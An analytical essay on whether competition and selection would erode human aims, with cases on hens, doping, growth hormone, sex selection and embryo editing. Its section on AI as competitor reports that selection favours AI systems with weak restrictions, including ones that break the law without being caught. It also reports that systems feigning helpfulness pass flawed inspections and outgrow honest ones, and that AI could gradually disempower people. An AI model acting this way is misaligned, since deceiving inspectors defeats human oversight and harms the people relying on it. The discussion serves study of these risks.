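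Suppose one type of person spends less time on friendship and art, and leaves 2% more descendants per generation as a result. The ratio of this type to everyone else then grows by 2% each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, the type has to go from 1 for every 99 others to 99 for every 1, which is a 9,801-fold increase in the ratio. The number of generations this takes is about

ln(9,801) / 0.02 ≈ 460.

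*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same rule to competing AI systems, dividing the logarithm of the required change by the difference in growth rates.

At 25 years per generation, 460 generations would take humans 11,500 years. After the first 2,500 years, the type would still make up only about 7% of the population. The process is much faster if the advantage is larger or the generations are shorter:

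| Extra descendants per generation | Generations needed | At 25 years each | At one year each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 | 11,500 years | 460 years | 9 years |
| 20% | 50 | 1,250 years | 50 years | 1 year |
| 100% | 13 | 330 years | 13 years | 3 months |

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) focuses mostly on very short generations. He considers uploads, minds copied from human brains and run on computers. They could duplicate themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to keep running. Those that spent anything on pleasure would be outcompeted by those that spent everything on work and copying.

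Bostrom describes two ways this could end. Minds might hand over arithmetic, then language, then their own decisions to specialised modules that are more efficient. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. Alternatively, the workers might stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. People enjoy humour, love and sport partly because these helped their ancestors, but they may not stay useful.

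Selection might preserve art and humour if people used them to advertise their abilities, as a peacock uses its tail. Bostrom doubts this would last. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly with fewer resources.

He also points out that a type can lose either by dying out or by keeping its numbers while its share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported good lives. People who care mainly about those who already exist would find it much less alarming.

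Selection also requires that children resemble their parents in the relevant way. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study. Suppose a similar group starts as 2% of the population and has eight children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all the children stay, the group will be a majority after three generations. If 80% leave, only 1.6 children per couple will stay on average, and the group will shrink.

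The advantage also has to last long enough for selection to act on it. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to take full effect, because practices that suited one period were out of date in the next. He warns that selection could take full effect if technological progress eventually stopped. For biological humans, though, a 2% advantage that has to last 11,500 years is a minor threat to a target chosen this century. Parents copying one another's embryo choices could change the population far sooner.

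### Firms and states that adopt what pays

Firms and states can copy their rivals without waiting for a new generation. Suppose a drug lets staff work well for fourteen hours a day but weakens their attachment to their families. It saves firms 8% of their sales, and those that use it cut their prices by 8%. A firm with a 5% profit margin whose managers hate the idea must then use the drug anyway, match the lower prices at a loss, or lose customers.

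*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two effects of this kind of pressure. The least conscientious companies and countries grow faster and so gain power, and the more conscientious ones lower their standards to keep up. It also notes that competition between firms makes goods cheaper, and that competition in science favours ideas that are true or useful. Whether the drug spreads therefore depends partly on whether staff can refuse it and find work elsewhere, because an employer that needs scarce workers has to offer them a life they want.

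Countries face similar pressure. If two countries start out equally rich, but one restricts enhancement and grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%, the second country's economy will be more than two and a half times as large after a century. The first country can still keep its policy unless the second conquers it, pressures it or draws away its people. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

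Competition is more likely to erode a target if pursuing it puts its supporters at a disadvantage against rivals. Curing disease should be fairly safe as long as economies need healthy workers. Greater contentment could be harder to maintain if contented people worked less, and a long pause for reflection would be the hardest unless rivals paused too.

Bostrom concludes that no country could solve the problem alone. If one country favoured good lives over output, selection would reappear between countries, and that country might abandon the policy before its rivals overtook it. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It could tax the dangerous competitive types and subsidise the kinds of life that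 people value, so it wouldn't have to ban every competitive type.

He claims only that past progress gives little assurance against his scenarios, not that they will happen. He also accepts that a singleton could turn into a permanent global tyranny, so his argument doesn't show that anyone should try to create one now.

### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi's term "evolutionary future" describes how a future comes about, not whether it is bad. It excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as that between shops. His main historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could support larger populations and win fights over land, even though early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers.

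He argues that one of three conditions would have to hold for humanity to choose its future. A world government could forbid harmful practices that bring an advantage. States could agree to avoid such practices and make the agreement hold. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

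P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed.

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would get a lower bound of 21%. To get below 1%, they could put each at 20%, which requires a lot of confidence that the world will find some way to avoid this outcome. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't defend particular numbers. He adds that we should reduce the result by the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first.

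The argument's weak point is its assumption that unrestrained competition must lead to an outcome almost nobody would choose. Competition might favour practices people want anyway, such as better medicine. If there were an even chance of that, the bound of 21% would fall to about 10%. That is still too high to ignore, but the formula only combines guesses and provides no evidence for them.

### When AI is the competitor

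The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the theory of natural selection to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and variants that spread at different rates. AI meets all three conditions, because companies build many kinds of system, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with weak restrictions. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes make more money. Customers' preference for trustworthy systems counteracts this, but only if they can detect the cheating.

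Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. Economies and governments now serve people largely because they need people. When the paper appeared, workers had been paid about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers bought about 70% of it. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work, those reasons would weaken. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers would also have less reason to keep its people healthy, even if AI had made treatments cheap.

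In the earlier examples, competition pushes human bodies and minds towards whatever traits win. But if AI outperforms even enhanced people, human traits will stop mattering to economic success. Some of the earlier pressure would then disappear, since firms would have no reason to drug workers they no longer employed. Parents could still compete for status, but their children's talents would give them little bargaining power over the firms and states that controlled the technology.

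Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In a more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Even then, people might have plenty of entertainment, and AI's progress in medicine might give them drugs that easily produce pleasant moods. AI could largely solve biology while people lose the power to decide how the results are used.

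*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because voters who had lost their jobs might interrupt that progress while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion. The economic argument can't establish whether voters or companies would act in time, because that depends on politics.

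Lo and Zhao ask whether AI's dependence on people would protect people. In their model, an AI system that helps people gives up some of its own growth. If it gives up 5% per AI generation and gets nothing in return, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after fifty generations. Making people richer doesn't prevent this decline if all AI systems share the benefit, because the selfish ones receive it without helping.

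The helpful type can survive if people specifically reward it, for example by restoring helpful systems first after a failure that affects many copies at once. This works only if people can tell the two types apart and the systems still need human help. Judging the systems also takes effort, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

Heavy punishment can also fail because inspectors make mistakes. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge one system in ten. With a 30% penalty on growth, honest systems grow fastest. With a 90% penalty, systems that pretend to be helpful grow fastest, because they always pass inspection while honest ones are sometimes punished by mistake. Bostrom's taxes on dangerous types could have the same effect. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities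 involved.

### Winners who keep their values

A group can win a competition and still value other things. Assadi describes a strategy in which a group competes as hard as its rivals until it is safe from them, and only then spends its resources on what it values. People who cared about art could postpone it for a century and then return to it. But the strategy works only if the group eventually becomes safe and still holds the same values when it does. If the group rewards hard work and suspicion for a century, its members might no longer care about art.

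Technology could make values easier to preserve. Assadi suggests that AI systems might indefinitely keep the goals people choose for them, since they needn't age and operators could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. Leaders who didn't age could also stay in office, so ending ageing might slow changes in a society's values. Slower change would preserve bad values as effectively as good ones. Bostrom adds that advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance. Those who valued good lives could then bargain for protection before anyone knew which alliance would win.

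The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of the prediction but is less troubled by it. He calls the present a "dream time", in which people are unusually rich and can afford habits that don't help them compete. He expects our descendants to eventually value reproduction for its own sake. But competition produced every human life so far, and he thinks those lives have been worth living on average. He wouldn't consider it terrible if later generations communicated by text and mostly lost interest in music. He is more afraid of a single world power that decays with no rival to replace it.

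This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve today's tastes forever, since every generation has lost some of its ancestors' values. It is less convincing against Bostrom's unconscious society. Conscious animals have done well against other animals, but they have never competed with machines that could do the same work without being conscious. Bostrom also notes that the historical record is a biased sample, because only planets where evolution produced thinking beings have anyone to judge how well it went.

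## How far competition has overridden such aims, and what has restrained it

Animal breeders can test part of this argument directly, because they decide which animals reproduce. The human cases are less controlled, but they show whether athletes, parents and firms have behaved as the theory predicts.

### Hens chosen alone and hens chosen by the cage

Suppose a farmer keeps hens in cages of twelve and wants more eggs. One hen has a gene that makes her bully the others away from the food. She lays 20 extra eggs a year, but each of her 11 cage mates lays 5 fewer, so the cage loses 35. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers will pick the bully. Once every hen has the gene, each lays 35 fewer eggs a year than before, because the 20 she gains by bullying don't make up for the 55 she loses to being bullied.

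William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole cages instead. From 1982 he housed hens with their half-sisters and kept or rejected each family as a group. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir reports that the yearly death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone. Output rose from 91 eggs per hen to 237, mostly because the hens survived twice as long.

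*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) compares these group-selected hens with a commercial line whose breeders had kept selecting hens by their output in single cages. The commercial hens laid the most eggs when they lived alone. In cages of twelve, 89% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 20% of the group-selected hens and 54% of an unselected line from the same original stock. The hens had untrimmed beaks and lived under full-strength lights. Commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights to reduce pecking, so fewer hens would die there.

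Breeders can get some of the same benefit by housing relatives together, even if they still choose individuals. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) selected quail for weight and changed only which birds shared a cage (*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*). Weight rose ten times as fast in the family cages as in the mixed ones, and 6.6% of the birds in family cages died, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages. A bully that lives with its relatives harms birds that share its genes, which lowers the whole family's ranking.

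These experiments are strong evidence that selecting the best individuals can make a population worse off. They are also some evidence for Amodei's view that cooperation wins, since the gentler hens were more productive once cages competed with each other. But in both cases a breeder set the rules and could discard whole families.

Parents who select embryos are closer to the commercial breeders. A polygenic score for income, for example, would come from data on individuals, so genes that help someone take a larger share of a team's pay would raise the score, regardless of what the rest of the team lost. Researchers could partly correct this by studying how people's genes affect their colleagues and classmates, but they would need far more data.

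### Doping with and without rules

Sport is the clearest human case of competition for relative position, because only one athlete can win. Anti-doping agencies have tried for decades to stop athletes from doping, but nobody knows exactly how well they have succeeded.

At the 2011 World Athletics Championships, 0.5% of drug tests were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, while an anonymous survey put the share of athletes who had doped in the past year at 43.6%. A second survey of the same athletes put it at 21.2%, according to *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). In that survey, each athlete read five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so athletes who hadn't doped would average two. The amount by which the average for all athletes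 exceeded two was the estimated share who had doped.

The two methods gave 57.1% and 10.6% at that year's Pan-Arab Games. Petróczi and colleagues also estimate that 32% of the athletes at the World Championships didn't follow the second survey's instructions, so neither method is very reliable.

American athletes reported less doping when researchers asked them directly. In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024) found that 6.5–9.2% reported using a banned substance or method in the previous year. Cannabis use during competition was the most common, at 4.2%, and only 1.1% reported using anabolic agents such as steroids. Some athletes presumably lied. In 2021, the US Anti-Doping Agency punished about 1% of the athletes it tested.

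Testing therefore misses many dopers, but all but one of these estimates suggest that most athletes comply. The simple model of a race predicts less compliance with a rule that officials can barely enforce. Fear of disgrace, health worries and a sense of fairness may all discourage doping.

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, removed the rule against doping. Muller (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games* that 38 of the 42 athletes took banned substances under medical supervision over eight weeks. The organisers offered $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating a world record, and predicted several records. Only Kristian Gkolomeev beat one, swimming 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, in a type of suit that the Olympics has long banned. Three athletes who said they were drug-free won their events, according to the Irish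 Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, ran 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, well short of his best of 9.76.

This is weak evidence that doping doesn't work. Eight weeks is a short time to build muscle, few of the world's best athletes entered, and some of the people who set the official records may have doped too. The 90% doping rate is also a poor guide to what ordinary athletes would do without rules, because this event attracted people willing to dope.

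The Enhanced Games show that people will take drugs even when the drugs don't give a decisive advantage. The money may matter more than the records. Dowling and Thurston (2026), in *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, put the prize fund at $25 million and describe the event as marketing for the parent company's health and longevity products. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports Armstrong's claim that eight national team members, some of them world champions or Olympic gold medallists, asked him how to enter next time.

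### Growth hormone for healthy short children

Doctors began giving growth hormone in 1958 to children whose bodies made too little. They took it from the glands of dead people, so supplies were small. Laboratories could make it from 1985, and doctors then found many more uses for it. *Controversies in the Definition and Treatment of Idiopathic Short Stature (ISS)* argues that the supply of the hormone determined the diagnosis, rather than the other way round. The FDA's approval for the shortest 1.2% of healthy children came in 2003, and European regulators had not followed by 2017, according to *Medicalising short children with growth hormone?*

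Growth hormone has a small effect on adult height. *Growth hormone significantly increases the adult height of children* (Sotos and Tokar, 2014) puts the usual gain at under 4 centimetres, although a few studies with higher doses found 7 or 8. If adult heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, a gain of 4 would move someone from the shortest 1.2% to roughly the shortest 5%. *Pharmacogenomics applied to recombinant human growth hormone responses in children* gives a British cost of £6,000 to £24,000 per centimetre, so those 4 centimetres would cost between £24,000 and £96,000.

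It is also unclear whether the extra height improves the children's lives. *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations* describes how the FDA called a 7-centimetre gain "clinically meaningful" even though earlier studies had found no improvement in the children's psychological state or quality of life. The agency treated height as the benefit because shortness is a disadvantage.

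Demand for growth hormone injections has nevertheless risen quickly in South Korea. *Adverse events from growth hormone shots hit new high amid rising prescriptions* (Lim, 2026) reports that prescriptions rose from about 895,000 in 2020 to 1.62 million in 2024, while the number of children fell. Reports of medical problems after the injections rose from 1,189 in 2021 to 1,910 in 2025, but these include infections that the hormone may not have caused. Asia Business Daily's *"Spine Breaker" Height Growth Injection* reports that the injections can cost about 10 million won (roughly $7,000) a year and that, according to the drug ministry, nobody has confirmed that they work in the general population.

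Parents describe the decision much as the theory would predict. Zhang (2026), in *China dad's growth hormone choice for daughter sparks height debate*, reports that one Chinese father defended giving his daughter growth hormone as a worthwhile investment, saying she had only one chance to grow.

But this race hasn't gone very far. In a 2025 survey of 2,012 Korean parents, 4.6% said their children had received growth hormone, including those with a medical need (Asia Business Daily's *Korean Society of Pediatric Endocrinology Surveyed 2,012 Parents*). If all those children grew 4 centimetres taller, the average height would rise by less than 2 millimetres, so they would keep nearly all their advantage. A cheap pill that reliably added 10 centimetres would be a much better test of parents' restraint. In the same survey, 28% of parents had already given their children supplements sold for height.

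### Sons in Asia, and South Korea's recovery

Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. When ultrasound scans let parents in several Asian countries learn the sex before birth, some aborted female fetuses. In South Korea the ratio reached 116.5 boys per 100 girls in 1990, and among third and later children it went above 200 a few years later. China's ratio reached about 121 in 2004. The demographer Fengqing Chao and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sex selection had prevented about 23 million female births worldwide since 1970.

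Parents wanted sons for reasons such as support in old age and continuing the family line, but the harm fell largely on other people. At South Korea's peak sex ratio, about one in seven boys born that year would be unable to marry a woman of the same age, even if everyone wanted to marry. In China, the shortage of women seems to have started a second competition, in saving. The economists Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang found that families with sons saved more where women were scarcer, apparently to make their sons more attractive as husbands. They estimated that this could explain about half of the rise in Chinese household saving between 1990 and 2007.

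South Korea's ratio of boys to girls had returned to normal by about 2007. The government had banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987 and toughened the penalties in 1994, but the law probably wasn't the main reason. Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta attributed about three-quarters of the decline in the wish for sons to changing attitudes across society, and most of the rest to more people living in cities and getting an education. India banned prenatal sex tests in 1994 and still had about 111 boys per 100 girls in 2011.

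The Korean recovery shows that a large population can abandon a harmful reproductive choice within a generation, even while the technology gets cheaper. It is less reassuring about height or intelligence, because parents have a reason to copy neighbours who choose taller children, since an untreated child falls further behind. With sex selection, parents have a reason to choose differently from their neighbours, since a daughter becomes more sought after as a wife when other families choose sons.

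### Money follows short trials

Firms can shift research away from its intended aim even when no one is enhancing children. A government might want cancer research to save as many years of life as possible, but companies also care how soon they can sell a drug, partly because its patent keeps running during the trials.

In the 2015 study that Teslo cites on investment in cancer research, the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams attributed the extra money for blood cancers to shorter trials. They estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7–23%. If that effect compounds, getting it there five years sooner would raise investment by 40–180%. They also found that companies run far more trials on advanced cancer, where patients die sooner, than on early cancer or prevention, and estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone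 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays for solid tumours.

Blood cancers may also attract money because doctors can sample blood repeatedly, which makes these cancers easier to study. The estimate of lost years depends on assumptions about what the missing research would have found. But the general pattern is plausible, and the effect could be larger for ageing than for any cancer.

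This distortion is easier to correct than a race between parents. A government can pay for long trials or start a drug's period of protection when the drug reaches the market. It can also accept more surrogate endpoints, but that risks repeating the mistake made with heart rhythm drugs.

### Small families and shared benefits

Low fertility in rich countries appears to be a large counterexample to the theory of selection. Families there could afford to raise many more children than their ancestors did, but they have fewer, which they would not do if they mainly wanted descendants. South Korea's fertility fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, while a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. At South Korea's rate, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

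The example shows that people can ignore reproductive competition for several generations, but not necessarily forever, because groups like the Hutterites could still slowly become more common.

Competition may also be partly responsible for low fertility. Korean parents spent about 29 trillion won on private tutoring in 2024, and about 80% of schoolchildren received some. The economists Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum built a model in which parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. They estimated in 2024 that fertility would be 28% higher if parents didn't care about this. The result depends on the model, but it suggests that parents have fewer children partly so that they can spend more on helping each one compete.

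Vaccines are better evidence that competition doesn't override every aim. A child immune to measles doesn't make other children worse off, and can't infect them. If each case would infect 15 people when no one is immune, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/15, or about 93%, of people are immune. The usual difficulty is that too few people get vaccinated. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccination had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. Rival states can share this aim too, as the Soviet Union and the United States did when they both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox during the Cold War.

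### Assadi's conditions applied to enhancement

Assadi's three conditions were a world government, strong coordination between states and a strong defensive advantage.

No world government exists to regulate enhancement, and one seems unlikely soon. Existing international bodies mostly depend on rewards and mild penalties. Assadi cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are trying to build weapons. An agency for reproductive technology could offer expertise in the same way, but would have little to withhold from a rich country with its own clinics.

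Coordination looks more promising. Assadi cites the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries and the worldwide limits on CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. He also describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places and a reason to report cheats. These examples have advantages that enhancement may lack. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, the fishers could see one another's boats, and no country has yet lost anything important by forbidding cloning.

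Rules on heritable genome editing are the closest existing test. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. China jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first edited babies in 2018, and has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime with a sentence of up to seven years. The American restriction, which stops the FDA from considering applications for trials of edited embryos, is less secure because it is part of an annual spending law that Congress has to keep renewing.

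In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year, the San Francisco company Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study editing embryos to prevent disease. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not go ahead unless research showed that editing was safe. Manhattan Genomics also wants to prevent inherited diseases, while Bootstrap Bio has shown interest in enhancement as well.

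The bans have probably delayed editing, but they haven't faced much pressure yet, because the technique is still unsafe and embryo selection can prevent many of the same diseases. If a clinic could safely add ten IQ points, a ban would be much harder to maintain. Even if only one country allowed it, parents could travel there, as they already do for surrogacy.

Inspectors could in principle detect some edits by comparing a child's DNA with the parents'. A particular protective variant arises by new mutation in fewer than one in ten million births, so a child with several such variants that neither parent carries almost certainly came from an edited embryo. But embryo selection would leave no such evidence, because every variant comes from the parents. And few people would accept a government that sequenced every family.

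Defence protects countries more than it protects families. A nuclear-armed state doesn't have to match its rivals' enhancements to avoid conquest, and enhancement is slow to affect a country's power. If a rival's parents select a tenth of all babies, and each of those babies gains 5 IQ points, the country's newest adults twenty years later will average only half a point more. Other countries can watch the results and copy the programme if it works. States also keep costly rules for decades without collapsing. Assadi notes that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer.

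A family has no such defence, since its child will compete with enhanced children for university places and jobs. Parents are therefore likely to push for enhancement before generals do.

### Testing, subsidies and taxes

Anti-doping rules are a poor model for controlling what parents do. Athletes agree to be tested when they enter a competition, and a sports federation can ban those who cheat. A society can't fairly ban a child from school for having edited genes, so any penalty would have to fall on clinics, doctors or parents. Clinics are the easiest to regulate because they need licences, equipment and trained staff. Governments can also regulate advertising. South Korea's drug ministry inspected how hospitals and pharmacies advertised growth hormone, according to Asia Business Daily's *MFDS and Local Governments to Inspect Advertising of Growth Hormone* (2025).

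Subsidies make sense for treatments that improve health, especially those that also protect other people. They would stop poorer families from falling behind and encourage more people to get vaccinated. For a positional trait such as height, they would mostly extend wasteful treatment to more people. About 240,000 children are born in South Korea each year. If a growth treatment worked for all of them and each took it for five years at 10 million won a year, the public would pay 12 trillion won a year, and everyone's height rank would stay the same.

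A tax can work better if the government knows how much of the benefit is positional. In the earlier example of two families, enhancement cost a family 2 units, and getting ahead took 5 units from the other child. A tax of 5 units would make the family pay for that loss. The family would then choose enhancement only if the direct benefit to its own child exceeded the 2-unit cost. The tax would stop a purely positional change but still allow an immune treatment worth 4 units.

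Kim, Tertilt and Yum's model gives a more realistic example. The policy that most helped the present generation combined a 22% tax on education spending with moderate payments to parents. It reduced education spending by 39% and raised fertility by about 11%. But later generations might be worse off, because less schooling would leave them with fewer skills. Taxing intelligence enhancement would raise the same problem, since it would discourage discoveries as well as competition for rank. Height is an easier case, although officials would still have to distinguish children with a growth disease from those whose parents want an advantage.

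Taxes also favour the rich, who can pay and still enhance, while a strict ban can drive people to illegal suppliers. South Korea banned most private tutoring in 1980, but many families hired tutors secretly, and the Constitutional Court struck the ban down in 2000. A tax on embryo selection would be even harder to enforce, because selection is less visible than height or tutoring and couples could have it done abroad.

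### Which targets are most exposed

Competition is more likely to override a target if abandoning it gives an individual an advantage, if that advantage grows as others abandon it too, and if cheating is hard to detect.

| Target | Exposure | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing infections and curing disease | Low | Families relying on other people's immunity; firms avoiding slow trials |
| Slowing ageing | Low once a treatment exists | Firms choosing treatments they can prove sooner |
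| Happiness or contentment | Uncertain | Employers and states preferring people who work harder |
| Free choice of children's traits | High for height and academic rank | Parents keeping up with other parents |
| Postponing permanent changes | Highest | A single country or clinic going first |

Health is the safest aim as long as economies need healthy workers, and one person's good health seldom makes anyone else worse off. Slowing ageing has similar advantages, since people who stay fit can work longer and need less care.

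None of the cases directly tests what happens when the aim is greater happiness. The hen case suggests that less aggression can raise output, so a happier population wouldn't necessarily be outcompeted.

Competition could pressure parents into enhancing their children even if the law let them refuse, just as many Korean parents already feel they have to pay for tutoring. The pressure would be strongest for traits that schools and employers use to rank people, and weakest for traits such as eye colour, where nobody falls behind by choosing differently.

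Postponement is the aim most vulnerable to competition because it requires everyone with the technology to wait. The slow growth of children partly offsets this, since one reckless clinic would produce a few hundred babies, who would take twenty years to grow up. Other countries could use that time to study the children and tighten their rules. They would have much less time with a drug for adults, which could spread through an industry in months.
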